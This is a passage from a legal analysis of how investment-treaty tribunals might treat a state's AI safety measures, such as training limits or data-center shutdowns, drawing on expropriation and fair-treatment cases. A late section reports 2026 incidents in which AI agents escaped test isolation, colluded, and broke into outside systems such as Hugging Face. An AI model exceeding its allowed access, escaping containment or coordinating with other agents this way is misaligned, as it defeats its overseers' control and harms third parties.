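In 1993 Metalclad, an American waste company, bought a Mexican firm to build a hazardous waste landfill in the state of San Luis Potosí. According to the award published by ICSID, the firm already had federal permits, and federal officials assured Metalclad it needed nothing more. Metalclad was building openly when the municipality ordered it to stop in October 1994 because it had no local construction permit. The company applied for one, resumed work and finished the landfill in March 1995, but demonstrators blocked the opening. That December the town council refused the permit at a meeting nobody had told Metalclad about. In September 1997, days before leaving office, the state governor declared the area a reserve for rare cacti, and the landfill never opened.

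The tribunal defined expropriation very broadly in its 2000 award. Its definition included "covert or incidental interference with the use of property" that deprives the owner of all or a significant part of the property's use or expected economic benefit, even if the state gains nothing. The cactus decree alone would have been expropriation by that standard, and the tribunal said it did not need to consider why the governor had issued it. It awarded Metalclad $16.685 million, based on what the company had spent.

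This is the "sole effects" test, a label that IISD's *Metalclad v. Mexico* (2011) applies to the case. Under it, State C would have to pay for a permanent shutdown however dangerous the AI systems in the data center were. But the award gives the test less support than its reputation suggests. The tribunal's main finding rested on the federal assurances and the municipality's lack of authority over hazardous waste, so the government's conduct mattered considerably. The tribunal set motives aside only in discussing the decree, and it said this part was not strictly necessary to its conclusion.

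Mexico then challenged the award in British Columbia, the arbitration's legal seat. The law report *United Mexican States v. Metalclad Corporation* (2021) summarizes Justice Tysoe's 2001 ruling that the tribunal had erred on fair treatment by adding a duty of transparency from a different chapter of NAFTA. The main expropriation finding depended on that error, so he set it aside, but he let the finding about the decree stand. He said the tribunal's definition of expropriation was broad enough to cover a legitimate rezoning, but he had no power to correct it.

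Some tribunals have since been much more reluctant to second-guess land-use decisions. In January 2026 ICSID published an award rejecting a German investor's €90 million claim against China over an eviction and the demolition of its buildings. The arbitrators wrote that a tribunal is not a "municipal zoning" authority, according to Law360's *Tribunal Finds Jurisdiction, Rejects German Investor's 90M Euro Claim Against China* (2026).

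### Weighing the loss against the purpose: Tecmed v. Mexico

Three years after *Metalclad*, a tribunal decided a dispute over another Mexican landfill. IISD's *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2011) recounts that the Mexican subsidiary of Tecmed, a Spanish company, bought the site in 1996 for roughly 34 million pesos. It operated under a federal permit that it had to renew every year. In November 1998 the environmental agency refused to renew the permit and ordered the landfill to close. The agency said the company had put too much waste in one part of the site and had temporarily stored waste bound for other places. Local residents had also been protesting because the landfill was only about eight kilometers from Hermosillo.

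In *Tecnicas Medioambientales Tecmed S.A. v. The United Mexican States* (2003), the ICSID tribunal first considered the investor's loss. The landfill's closure was permanent, and nobody could use the land for anything else because of the waste buried in it. The tribunal then asked whether the burden on the investor was reasonably proportionate to the government's aim, a test it took from the European Court of Human Rights.

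Mexico failed that test. Its own inspectors had treated the breaches as minor and fined the company for them, and there was no evidence that the landfill endangered public health. The company had also agreed to move to another site. The tribunal concluded that the agency had responded mainly to political pressure, and that the protests were not the kind of emergency that could justify closing the site without compensation. It awarded the company about $5.5 million plus interest.

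This test would be easier for State C to pass than one based on effect alone, but the state would need evidence. If officials had inspected the data center and found only paperwork errors, a permanent shutdown would look much like the order in *Tecmed*. If they had found a model trying to break out of its test environment, and less drastic measures had failed, the shutdown would be much easier to defend.

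### Regulation for the public welfare

The police powers doctrine gives states the most room to regulate. The Canadian company Methanex made methanol, an ingredient of the gasoline additive MTBE. After MTBE turned up in California's drinking water, the state commissioned a study from the University of California, and in 1999 the governor ordered a ban. Methanex sought about $970 million from the United States under NAFTA, saying it had lost customers, market share and goodwill.

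The tribunal rejected Methanex's whole claim in 2005 and ordered the company to pay the US government's legal costs. In its view, a non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose, adopted with due process, is not expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor that it would not regulate. No one had made Methanex such a promise, and the company had entered a market where regulators were known to review chemicals constantly and ban some of them.

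The exception for specific promises could matter for AI because governments compete for data centers. If State C attracted the owner by promising in writing not to restrict training for ten years, *Methanex* would help the owner rather than the state.

NAFTA covered only measures "relating to" an investor or its investment, and the *Methanex* tribunal held that an indirect effect was not enough. California had banned MTBE, and Methanex only supplied an ingredient to the companies that made it. A compute owner might have the same problem if a training limit applied only to the AI developers it supplies. The Korea–US agreement also uses the words "relating to." Because the *Methanex* tribunal decided that it lacked jurisdiction for this reason, it did not strictly need to make its statement about expropriation, though later tribunals have often relied on it.

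*Saluka v. Czech Republic* (2006) is more important for shutdown orders, because the investor lost virtually everything. Saluka, a Dutch company in the Japanese Nomura group, held 46 percent of IPB, one of the four big Czech banks. All four had too many bad loans. The government rescued the other three, in which it still had large stakes, but not IPB. In June 2000 the central bank put IPB into forced administration, and within days the administrator sold IPB's business to a competitor for one crown, leaving Saluka's shares worthless.

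The tribunal still found no expropriation, because the central bank had lawfully used an ordinary regulatory power against a failing bank. It held that a state owes no compensation for general regulations commonly accepted as within its police powers. It added that international law has not yet settled which regulations those are, so tribunals have to decide case by case. An owner would certainly point out that governments have long closed insolvent banks but have little history of closing data centers because of what an AI system might do.

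Saluka did win on fair and equitable treatment. The government had helped IPB's competitors without a good reason for excluding IPB, and had not dealt fairly with the bank's rescue proposals.

Philip Morris lost on both grounds in a case against Uruguay that ran alongside its failed claim against Australia. Uruguay allowed tobacco companies to sell only one variety of each brand, to keep smokers from thinking that a "gold" or "blue" version was safer. It also made health warnings cover 80 percent of the front and back of each pack, up from 50 percent. The company's local subsidiary stopped selling seven of its 13 varieties. Philip Morris claimed about $22 million under the Switzerland-Uruguay treaty.

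In 2016 the tribunal found that the larger warnings did not come close to expropriation, since the brands still appeared on the remaining fifth of the pack. On the one-variety rule, it found that the subsidiary's business as a whole had kept enough of its value. The tribunal also rejected the expropriation claim on a second ground, that Uruguay had acted in good faith to protect public health, without discrimination and in proportion to its aim. This tribunal therefore treated proportionality as part of the police powers doctrine too.

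Philip Morris also argued that the rules breached the FET standard because they were arbitrary and defeated its legitimate expectations. The majority disagreed, saying that tribunals should defer heavily to governments on public health and that Uruguay did not need its own studies because it could rely on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty and the research behind it. It added that Uruguay had never promised to freeze its tobacco laws, and that a cigarette company could only have expected them to get stricter. One arbitrator, Gary Born, dissented on the one-variety rule, arguing that officials had adopted it with very little deliberation and that no other country had such a rule. The tribunal ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million toward Uruguay's costs.

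A government defending an AI safety rule could use much of this reasoning, but it would have no equivalent of the tobacco treaty to rely on. The harm from smoking was also far better established than the harm from any particular training run.

*Chemtura v. Canada* (2010) suggests that a government can defend itself without such certainty if it follows a proper process. Chemtura, an American company, sold canola seed treatments containing the pesticide lindane. Canada's pesticide regulator concluded after a special review in 2001 that lindane posed unacceptable risks to the workers who handled it. When Chemtura would not withdraw its products on the terms offered, the regulator cancelled their registrations. An independent board later criticized parts of the review. The regulator then re-evaluated lindane, gave the company more opportunity to comment, and again decided against it.

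Chemtura sought nearly $80 million and lost. The tribunal found that it had not suffered a substantial deprivation, because lindane products had always made up a fairly small part of its Canadian sales. The tribunal added that the regulator had in any case acted within its mandate, without discrimination, and because of growing concern about lindane's dangers. It declined to judge the science, but noted that other countries had been restricting lindane since the 1970s.

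### Expropriation annexes in newer treaties

Many older treaties simply prohibit expropriation and measures with an equivalent effect, so the tribunal has to choose between these approaches. The treaties in *Saluka* and *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* were of this kind, and both tribunals read the police powers doctrine into them as a matter of customary law. Newer treaties often include an annex that explains what indirect expropriation means.

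The annex to the Korea–US agreement tells tribunals to consider three factors:

- **The economic impact of the measure.** A fall in the investment's value is not enough by itself.
- **The investor's expectations.** These count if they are reasonable and the investor relied on them when it invested. A footnote says that an investor in a heavily regulated sector has less reason to expect that the rules will stay the same.
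- **The character of the government's action.** A tribunal can ask whether the state imposed a "special sacrifice" on one investor, beyond what anyone should have to bear for the public interest.

Under the annex, non-discriminatory regulations designed and applied to protect the public welfare are not indirect expropriation, "except in rare circumstances". Its examples of public welfare are safety, health, the environment and, at Korea's request, the stabilization of real estate prices. Its example of a rare circumstance is action that is extremely severe or disproportionate in light of its purpose or effect.

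An AI safety rule would fit easily under "safety", so a US company challenging a general Korean limit on AI training would start at a considerable disadvantage. The footnote about regulated sectors could help the company, because governments have regulated data centers much less than banks or pesticides. Korea would find it harder to defend an order shutting down a single site, since that could seem to impose a special sacrifice on the site's owner.

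An annex does not guarantee that the state will win. In *Bear Creek v. Peru* (2017), a Canadian company wanted to mine silver near the Bolivian border, where foreigners need special permission to hold mining rights. Peru granted it in 2007. In 2011 thousands of people, many of them from indigenous Aymara communities, protested against mining and blocked roads for weeks. That June, the government revoked the permission without first giving Bear Creek a chance to respond.

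The trade agreement between Canada and Peru had an annex much like the Korean one. The tribunal applied its factors and found indirect expropriation. Bear Creek could no longer mine, it had relied on a permission issued specifically to it, and Peru had not shown that the company's own conduct justified the revocation. Peru also invoked its police powers under customary law, but the tribunal held that the agreement's detailed list of exceptions excluded any others.

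Bear Creek sought more than $500 million and received about $18 million. One arbitrator, Philippe Sands, agreed that Peru was liable but would have halved the award because the company had done too little to win local support.

*Chemtura* and *Bear Creek* both involved a government withdrawing something it had previously allowed. In *Chemtura*, Canada had a specialist regulator's review of one product, and the company kept most of its business. In *Bear Creek*, Peru withdrew one company's only right to go ahead with a project, in the middle of a political crisis. A government that closed a data center the week after an AI accident, under pressure from protesters and with no technical findings, would risk a finding of indirect expropriation, as in *Bear Creek*.

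Even if an annex defeats the expropriation claim, the owner may still win a claim for unfair treatment, as a Canadian mining company did in *Eco Oro v. Colombia*.

### How much, for how long, and of what?

No fixed percentage defines a substantial deprivation, but the threshold is high. In *Glamis Gold v. United States* (2009), California required a Canadian company to refill the pits of a planned gold mine. The company's expert valued the project at $49 million before the new rules. The tribunal found that it was still worth more than $20 million under them and rejected the claim. In *Burlington v. Ecuador* (2012), the government raised to 99 percent its share of oil revenue above a reference price. The tribunal ruled that this was not expropriation because the company could still earn a return. It found expropriation only when Ecuador later took over the oil fields.

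Tribunals also expect the loss to last. Canada closed its border to exports of PCB waste for over a year in the 1990s, which stopped an American company, S.D. Myers, from treating the waste in Ohio. The tribunal said that a temporary deprivation could sometimes amount to expropriation, but that this closure had only delayed an opportunity. The tribunal in *Wena Hotels v. Egypt* (2000) did find expropriation, after a state-owned company had seized two hotels by force and held them for nearly a year. The seizure may have mattered more than the number of months. Some recent treaty texts, including the Canada–EU trade agreement, list a measure's duration as a separate factor.

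The hardest question is often how to define the investment against which the loss is measured. An investor can make almost any loss look total by defining its investment narrowly enough. Philip Morris lost all the value of seven cigarette varieties, but only part of the value of its Uruguayan business. The tribunal in *Electrabel v. Hungary* (2012) rejected a similar argument from the owner of a power plant after Hungary ended the plant's long-term contract to sell electricity. The tribunal reasoned that if investors could divide an investment into pieces and claim for one of them, the requirement of a severe loss would mean very little.

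Some tribunals have considered a single right on its own. In *Ampal-American v. Egypt* (2017), a dispute about a gas export business, the tribunal held that Egypt had expropriated a tax exemption it had granted for a fixed term. A compute owner would therefore have a better argument if State C had issued it a separate license for large training runs and then revoked that license. But if training was just one of several things its customers did with the machines, a tribunal would probably consider the data center as a whole.

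### Denmark's order to remove Huawei equipment

In a recent domestic case, a Danish company sued its own government under the Danish constitution over an order that is closer to an AI safety measure than the measures in most treaty disputes are. TDC NET, the country's largest digital infrastructure operator, had used Huawei equipment in its fiber network since 2011 and signed a new agreement with the Chinese company in 2020. A law that took effect in 2021 let the authorities ban such agreements to protect national security. In 2023 Denmark's Centre for Cybersecurity ordered TDC NET to remove the equipment.

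On June 24, 2026, the Eastern High Court ruled that the order was lawful but still an expropriation. The judges emphasized that TDC NET had built the network in good faith and that the ban in practice forced the company to replace all of it. They also said that the intervention "was specifically directed at TDC NET and went beyond ordinary regulation" (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*). The company had asked for 195 million kroner, but the court awarded 80 million, about $12 million, because it considered the company's estimate of its loss too uncertain (B.T., 2026, *Staten skal betale 80 millioner til TDC for at fjerne Huawei-udstyr*). The state's lawyers had argued that TDC NET chose to extend the agreement when it was already clear that Huawei had spied on it.

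The government appealed the ruling on the expropriation question to Denmark's Supreme Court on July 8, according to B.T.'s *Staten fortsætter opgør mod TDC i Højesteret* (2026). The court does not appear to have decided the case yet.

An investment tribunal might well have rejected the same claim. TDC NET had to replace an important network but kept operating, so a tribunal that looked at the whole business would probably not have found a substantial deprivation. The 2021 Danish law, as published in the official database Retsinformation, is also unusually explicit in promising full compensation whenever a ban amounts to expropriation.

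An opinion in a pending EU case supports the opposite view. Elisa, an Estonian telecom company, applied in 2022 for permission to use Huawei equipment, which the authorities considered a security risk. In March 2026, Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the EU's top court, proposed that restricting the use of such equipment limits how a company uses its property but does not deprive the company of it. Elisa would get compensation only if a national court found the burden disproportionately heavy, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026). Her opinion does not bind the judges.

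The Danish reasoning would help a data center owner that received an individual order to remove its chips or switch them off. It would help much less against a training limit that applied to everyone.

### The worked example

The table shows how the owner of the $10 billion data center might fare under each approach. These estimates are based on the cases above and assume that State C acts in good faith, does not discriminate and has made the owner no special promises.

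| Measure | Loss of cash flow | Effect alone | Proportionality | Police powers or a modern annex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection rule | 2% | Not expropriation | Not expropriation | Not expropriation |
| Training limit | 20% after re-letting | Probably not | Probably not | Not expropriation |
| Shutdown for 18 months | 100%, then none | Possible | Possible if the danger was slight | Unlikely |
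| Permanent shutdown | 100% | Very likely | Depends on the danger and the alternatives | Unlikely if the order is well founded |

The cost of the inspection rule is nowhere near a substantial deprivation, so a tribunal would have no need to examine State C's reasons.

#### Does re-letting the capacity defeat the claim?

Renting the same machines out for serving models would probably defeat an expropriation claim over the training limit, because it cuts the owner's loss to 20 percent of cash flow. Even if the owner found no new customers, it would lose only 50 percent, and Glamis Gold lost its case despite a larger drop in value. Leaving the machines idle on purpose would not strengthen the owner's claim, because a tribunal would ask what it could reasonably have earned from them.

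The owner might argue that its training business was a separate investment and that State C destroyed all of it, but the same buildings and chips would still earn 60 percent of their previous income. The argument is stronger if the rule cancelled a training license or long-term training contract that the owner held. A tribunal could then find that State C had expropriated the license or contract, and consider the income from re-letting only when calculating compensation.

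Debt can make the shareholders' percentage loss larger than the data center's. Suppose the owner has to pay its lenders $2 billion a year, which leaves $1 billion for shareholders before the training limit and $400 million after it. A shareholder could claim a 60 percent loss, although the data center's income before debt payments fell by only 20 percent. In cases like *Burlington*, tribunals have focused on whether the business can still operate and earn a return, so this argument would probably fail unless the limit made the company insolvent. Even then, State C could reply that the owner had chosen to borrow so much.

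#### A temporary shutdown

The 18-month shutdown is similar in length to the border closure in *S.D. Myers*, which suggests that it would not be expropriation. However, chips lose value much faster than a waste treatment business does. If the owner's chips are profitable for five years in total, they have three of those years left when State C acts. The shutdown would take half of that time, costing the owner $4.5 billion of the $9 billion it expected from the chips. Despite this heavy loss, the owner would get back a working site with a power connection, and it could install newer chips.

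An order with no end date would be riskier for the state. If State C kept extending a three-month shutdown, or set conditions for reopening that nobody could meet, a tribunal could treat the closure as permanent. Treaty cases take years, so the arbitrators would often know by the time they issued an award whether the data center had reopened. A short shutdown could also cause a permanent loss if it bankrupted the owner and the lenders took the site.

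#### A permanent shutdown

A permanent shutdown could easily meet the substantial deprivation requirement. State C might reply that the owner can still sell its chips and land, but the tribunal in *Metalclad v. Mexico* found that the company had completely lost its investment even though it still held more than 800 hectares. State C would have a better argument if the order banned only AI work and the owner could profitably run ordinary cloud services in the same building.

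The result would then depend on State C's reasons and the tribunal's approach. *Saluka* is the best precedent for the state, because the investor lost everything and the tribunal still found no expropriation. But IPB was a failing bank, and the central bank had clear evidence of this. The owner of a data center may have done nothing wrong, particularly if the danger came from a tenant's model. State C would have to explain why it could not instead remove the model, evict the tenant or limit what the machines were used for. Vattenfall and Germany settled, so their case did not decide how a tribunal would treat the closure of a lawful business for safety reasons.

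State C would be in a stronger position if it acted under a general law, published technical findings and let the owner respond before the order became final. In an emergency, it might have to switch the data center off before holding a hearing. It could reduce its risk by making the initial order temporary and deciding on permanent closure only after a review, as Canada's regulator did before it cancelled the lindane registrations.

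## Fair and equitable treatment when the rules change after the investment

An owner that cannot prove expropriation may still win by showing that the state treated it unfairly, as Saluka did after its bank shares became worthless. A claim for breach of fair and equitable treatment (FET) does not require a severe loss. The training limit in the worked example costs the owner 20 percent of its cash flow, which is probably too little for expropriation. But if the limit breached the FET standard, the owner could in principle claim the whole $600 million a year. Many AI safety rules would leave a data center running, so governments have more reason to expect FET claims than any other kind.

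### What makes treatment unfair

Few treaties define the standard, so tribunals have developed it case by case. Much of the argument usually concerns *legitimate expectations*. The investor must show that the state led it to expect something and that it relied on this expectation when it invested. McLaughlin cites *El Paso v. Argentina* (2011), in which an American energy company pointed to a speech by Argentina's president. The tribunal declined to treat the speech as a commitment, because politicians' general statements are widely known to be unreliable. A contract or an official letter to one company carries much more weight, and an informal assurance can count if it is specific enough.

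A state can also breach the standard by acting arbitrarily, for instance by harming an investor for no legitimate purpose. The government needs a genuine reason for its decision, but the decision does not have to be right.

Some tribunals ask whether the state's response was proportionate. In *Occidental v. Ecuador* (2012), an American oil company transferred 40 percent of its interest in an oil field without the required approval, and Ecuador cancelled the whole contract. The tribunal agreed that the company had broken the rules but thought the punishment was far too severe. It awarded the company $1.77 billion, which an annulment committee later cut to about $1 billion.

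Due process also matters. The gambling company in *Thunderbird v. Mexico* (2006) lost partly because Mexican officials had heard its evidence and given detailed reasons for their order. McLaughlin warns that a government that lets an AI system make such decisions may be unable to give any reasons. A regulator could have this problem if it used software to decide which training runs to block.

How badly a state must behave to breach its duty of fair and equitable treatment (FET) depends on the treaty. Many older bilateral treaties, and the Energy Charter Treaty, contain a *free-standing* FET clause, which promises fair treatment without tying it to any other legal standard. Other treaties promise only the *minimum standard of treatment* that customary international law requires. The classic statement of that minimum comes from the *Neer* case of 1926, about Mexico's investigation of the murder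 of an American mine superintendent. The commission said that a state breached the standard only if its conduct amounted to an outrage, bad faith or willful neglect of duty.

Modern tribunals have mostly set a lower threshold for a breach. In *Waste Management v. Mexico* (2004), the tribunal said that conduct could breach the minimum standard if it was arbitrary, grossly unfair, unjust or discriminatory. Some states have tried to keep the threshold high. Under a 2018 amendment to the Korea–US agreement, a state does not breach the standard merely by acting against an investor's expectations, even if the investor loses money.

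### Spain's solar subsidies

In 2007 Spain issued a decree that guaranteed solar plants generous prices for their electricity and said that later tariff revisions would not apply to plants already in the scheme. Investors built far more than the government had planned for, and the electricity system ran up a huge deficit. After several smaller cuts, Spain scrapped the tariffs in 2013 and 2014. It replaced them with payments meant to give a standard plant a "reasonable return" of about 7.4 percent before tax over its whole life, and what the plant had already earned counted toward that return. More than fifty treaty claims followed, according to WilmerHale.

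Two of the cases concern parts of Andasol, a complex of three plants in the province of Granada that generate electricity from the sun's heat. Antin, an infrastructure investor, held 45 percent of the first two plants. In *Antin v. Spain* (2018), the tribunal held that the Energy Charter Treaty allowed Spain to adjust its subsidies but required it to keep the essential features of a system it had used to attract investment. Spain had abolished those features, so the tribunal awarded Antin €112 million, which it later corrected to €101 million. This is the award that Australia's High Court recognized.

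The German investors in the third plant lost, although the treaty, the decree and the cuts were the same as in Antin's case. In *Stadtwerke München v. Spain* (2019), the majority held, with one arbitrator dissenting, that Spain had not promised in the 2007 decree to keep the tariffs unchanged. In its view, a careful investor would have known that Spain's Supreme Court had already let the government alter the subsidies, as long as plants still earned a reasonable return.

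Tribunals disagree about whether a general law can create a legitimate expectation or whether the state must promise something to the investor itself. The tribunal in *Masdar v. Spain* (2018) did not have to choose between these views, because Spanish officials had written to each of Masdar's three plants to confirm the tariff it would receive throughout its operating life. The tribunal said the letters were about as specific as a commitment could be, so Masdar won under either view. It awarded Masdar €64.5 million.

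Energy investors have recently lost some large claims under the same treaty. ČEZ, a Czech utility, sought €967 million from Bulgaria, claiming that regulatory and court decisions there had damaged its electricity distribution business, a coal plant and a biomass plant. The tribunal rejected every claim on the merits in an award of January 29, 2026, according to Arnold & Porter (2026), the law firm that defended Bulgaria. In July, ICSID published an award in which the tribunal unanimously rejected a €353 million claim against Germany by Irish and German investors over new wind power rules, according to Mealey's *Tribunal Dismisses Wind Power Investors' 353M Euro Claim Against Germany* (2026).

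A national AI strategy or a law offering tax breaks to data centers would be weaker support for a compute owner's claim than the Spanish decree, which was specific about future tariffs. Even Quinn Emanuel, writing for investors, accepts that treaties do not stop a state from changing its laws. An owner with a letter like Masdar's would have a much stronger claim, but only if the letter was about AI training.

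### Eco Oro v. Colombia

*Eco Oro v. Colombia* is probably the most useful precedent for an AI safety rule because the tribunal accepted Colombia's reason for its rule but still found the government's conduct unfair.

Eco Oro, a Canadian company, held a concession for a gold and silver deposit called Angostura, in the mountains north of Bogotá. Part of the area may lie in a *páramo*, a high-altitude wetland of the kind that supplies much of Colombia's water. The company had held mining rights there since 1994 and signed its concession contract in 2007. That same year an official atlas indicated that a páramo covered 54 percent of the concession. IISD's *Majority in Eco Oro v. Colombia finds violation of minimum standard* (2021) recounts what followed:

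- **2010.** Colombia banned mining in páramos and told Eco Oro to redo its environmental study. The company dropped its plan for an open pit and started planning an underground mine. Officials kept extending its exploration period and declared the project to be of national interest.
- **2014.** The government drew an official boundary for the páramo, with exceptions that let some existing projects continue.
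- **2016.** The Constitutional Court struck down the exceptions. Eco Oro started arbitration in December.
- **2017.** The Court struck down the boundary as well, because the government had not consulted the public.
- **2018.** The mining agency gave Eco Oro 30 days to submit its construction plan or risk a fine, although nobody knew where mining was legal.
- **2019.** Eco Oro gave up the concession.

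The trade agreement between Canada and Colombia has an expropriation annex much like Korea's. In 2021 the tribunal found that Eco Oro had suffered a substantial deprivation because it had lost its right to mine, but a majority held that the mining ban was a legitimate use of Colombia's police powers. The ban protected an important ecosystem and applied to every concession that overlapped with the páramo. Scientists were unsure how much damage mining would do, and the majority thought Colombia could reasonably err on the side of caution. Only something much worse than a "bureaucratic muddle" would have made the ban one of the annex's rare exceptions.

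A different majority then found that Colombia had breached the minimum standard of treatment. The government had granted the concession knowing about the overlap, and had encouraged the company for years. One part of the state wanted to protect the páramo while another wanted the royalties, and nobody resolved the conflict. Colombia had also refused Eco Oro more time for its construction plan while taking extra time to redraw the boundary. In its decision, published by italaw, the tribunal called this "arbitrary vacillation and inaction". It added that Colombia had done little about illegal miners in the same area, who cause more environmental damage than licensed ones. State C might face a similar complaint if it limited training in registered data centers but ignored developers that broke the rules elsewhere.

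In its defense, Colombia also relied on a clause saying that nothing in the agreement prevents a state from adopting measures necessary to protect life, health or natural resources, as long as they are not arbitrary or a disguised restriction on trade or investment. The tribunal held that this clause let Colombia keep its measures but did not excuse it from paying for the damage. It reasoned that the expropriation annex says explicitly when a measure is not a breach, so the two states would have used similar words here if they had meant to rule out compensation. The tribunal rejected a submission from Canada, the investor's own government, that no compensation would be due. *Eco Oro and the twilight of policy exceptionalism*, an article published by IISD, objects that the tribunal took only four pages to make the clause effectively irrelevant.

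#### The damages award

Eco Oro sought as much as $764 million, but in July 2024 the tribunal awarded it no damages. ICSID's *Eco Oro v. Colombia Award on Damages* (2024) explains that an investor can recover only the losses that the breach caused. The mining ban was lawful, so Eco Oro could not claim losses that the ban would have caused anyway.

The remaining loss was the chance to apply for an environmental license. Latham & Watkins, which represented Colombia, says in *Republic of Colombia Achieves Third Victory in Paramos Mining Ban Dispute* (2024) that Eco Oro had failed to prove it would have obtained one. The majority also could not estimate the company's chances without a final boundary, which Colombia still had not drawn. It acknowledged that Colombia might be benefiting from that failure. The tribunal did order Colombia to cover certain tax liabilities of the company, according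 to Mealey's *ICSID Publishes No-Damages Award In Mining Company Claim Against Colombia* (2024).

The tribunal's president, Juliet Blanch, was in the majority on expropriation, unfair treatment and damages, but which of her colleagues dissented depended on the question. Replacing one arbitrator could easily have changed the outcome.

Eco Oro (2025) has applied to have the award annulled. It argues that the tribunal ignored evidence about the sale prices of nearby concessions and contradicted its own earlier finding that the concession had become worthless. According to *Eco Oro seeks annulment of tribunal damage ruling*, the company expected the proceedings to take 18 to 36 months, which suggests a decision in 2027 or 2028.

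Two other Canadian companies lost their claims over the same páramo. Red Eagle sought more than 110 million Canadian dollars, but the tribunal found no breach toward the company, which had no vested right to mine, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Red Eagle v. Colombia*. Montauk Metals sought about $177 million, but its tribunal held that the ban was a legitimate measure taken in good faith, according to a statement by Colombia's legal defense agency reported in *World Bank tribunal rules against Canadian miner in legal dispute with Colombia*. An owner whose data center is already running is in a stronger position than any of the three companies, since none had begun commercial mining.

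### Windstream v. Canada

A state that pauses an activity because it knows too little about the danger should then try to learn more. Ontario did not do this after it halted offshore wind projects in 2011.

Windstream, an American company, signed a contract in August 2010 to sell the province of Ontario electricity from a planned wind farm in Lake Ontario. The following February, officials told the company on a conference call that the province was imposing a moratorium on offshore wind. They said there was too little research on turbines in freshwater lakes, but that the project was only on hold and would go ahead once the studies were complete. Talks about changing the contract to fit the moratorium failed. By May 2012 the delay had given both sides the right to terminate the contract, and no lender would finance the project.

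Windstream brought a claim under NAFTA. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award* (2016), the tribunal examined the government's emails and briefing papers in detail and found that officials had been worried about electricity prices and a coming election. But the officials were also genuinely concerned about the science, particularly how far from shore turbines should stand, and the tribunal could not find that the other motives were the main ones. It therefore concluded that the moratorium itself was not wrongful.

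Ontario's later conduct breached the minimum standard. The province carried out a few studies but abandoned many others, some for lack of money, and Canada's lawyers confirmed at the hearing that it planned no more. The tribunal said that Ontario could have finished the research, written rules and revived the contract, or excluded offshore wind for good and terminated the contract lawfully. Ontario did neither, which left Windstream in "legal and contractual limbo".

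Windstream had sought 475 million Canadian dollars, according to the Climate Litigation Database, and received about 25 million. The tribunal rejected its expropriation claim because the contract was still formally in force and the company could get back its 6 million dollar security deposit, a large share of its investment's value.

The moratorium continued, and in February 2020 the province's electricity operator terminated the contract. Windstream brought a second claim, for 291 million to 333 million Canadian dollars. According to Transnational Dispute Management, the tribunal decided in April 2026 that Canada had neither expropriated the investment nor treated the company unfairly since the first award, and it awarded no more money.

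### Applying the standard to a training limit

Suppose State C bans large training runs for six months so that experts can work out a safe limit. The experts never meet, and the ban stays in place for another two years. The owner in the worked example loses $50 million a month, or $1.5 billion over the 30 months.

Under the reasoning in *Windstream*, the first six months would probably be lawful, so the owner could not recover the $300 million it lost then. It has a stronger claim to the other $1.2 billion, because State C did nothing to resolve the uncertainty. But the *Eco Oro* damages award suggests that the owner would also have to show what the experts would have decided. If they would have allowed large runs again, the owner has a good case for much of the money. If they would have recommended a permanent limit, it would have lost the same amount anyway and might recover nothing.

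A permanent limit with clear reasons could therefore be safer for State C than a temporary one that it keeps extending. State C should also give owners time to adapt. McLaughlin thinks investors are unlikely to win a claim based on expectations about AI rules unless they have specific commitments, because the industry and its regulation are so new.

#### Evidence of danger

State C would not have to prove that a large training run would cause a disaster. The majority in *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* did not require Uruguay to carry out its own studies, and the tribunals in *Eco Oro* and *Windstream* accepted that a government may act before the science is settled. State C would not know exactly how large a training run has to be before it becomes dangerous, much as Ontario, in *Windstream*, did not know how far from shore turbines should be.

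A tribunal would still want to see why State C chose its threshold. Test results would help, especially if they showed that models above a certain size could do dangerous things that smaller models could not. Advice from a specialist agency or an independent panel would also help. Documents from before the decision would be more convincing than reports by experts whom State C hired for the arbitration. But if internal emails showed that ministers mainly wanted to free up electricity before an election, or to help a domestic AI company, the safety argument would look like a pretext.

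The owner would probably argue that a milder rule would have worked, such as one requiring stricter security, tests before release or a license for each large run. McLaughlin points out that a less restrictive alternative counted against Canada in *S.D. Myers*. The owner could also name another country that faces the same risk and regulates it more lightly. State C would have to answer these arguments, but it would not have to show that its rule was perfect.

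The AI company's openness may also matter. In *Genin v. Estonia* (2001), a bank had refused to tell regulators who ultimately owned its parent company, which helped Estonia justify revoking the bank's license. A developer that hid alarming test results would also strengthen the state's case. McLaughlin suggests that arbitrators may be more lenient if a company cannot explain its system than if it refuses to. A compute owner that only rents out machines may know little about what its tenants are training, so it is unclear how far a tribunal would hold a tenant's secrecy against the owner.

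#### The incidents and pauses of 2026

State C could point to recent events. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

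These incidents are good evidence that the danger is real, but weaker evidence for a training limit, because they happened while companies were testing models. The owner could argue that State C should have regulated the tests instead. State C could reply that the models got their hacking skills from training, and that even leading companies had failed to contain the models during tests.

Developers also paused some of their own work. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its report *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted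 the delay.

Both sides could use the pauses. They would help State C show that a limit on training is not arbitrary, since companies had stopped for safety despite strong commercial reasons to continue. Anthropic's delay is particularly helpful because it was a precaution. But OpenAI resumed after 11 days, with its frontier training cut off from the live internet. The owner could cite this as a milder measure that worked, and argue that a voluntary delay of a few weeks does not justify a permanent legal limit.

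Tribunals usually judge an owner's expectations as of the date it invested, so events in 2026 could not make an expectation formed in 2023 unreasonable. An owner that invests in 2027 will struggle to argue that it did not foresee limits on training. Many campuses are built in stages, and a tribunal might treat a hall built in 2024 differently from one added after the incidents. Even the earlier investor would need some basis for its expectation beyond the absence of a law limiting training in 2023, because that absence was not a promise that no such law would follow.

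### Tax agreements, permits and stabilization clauses

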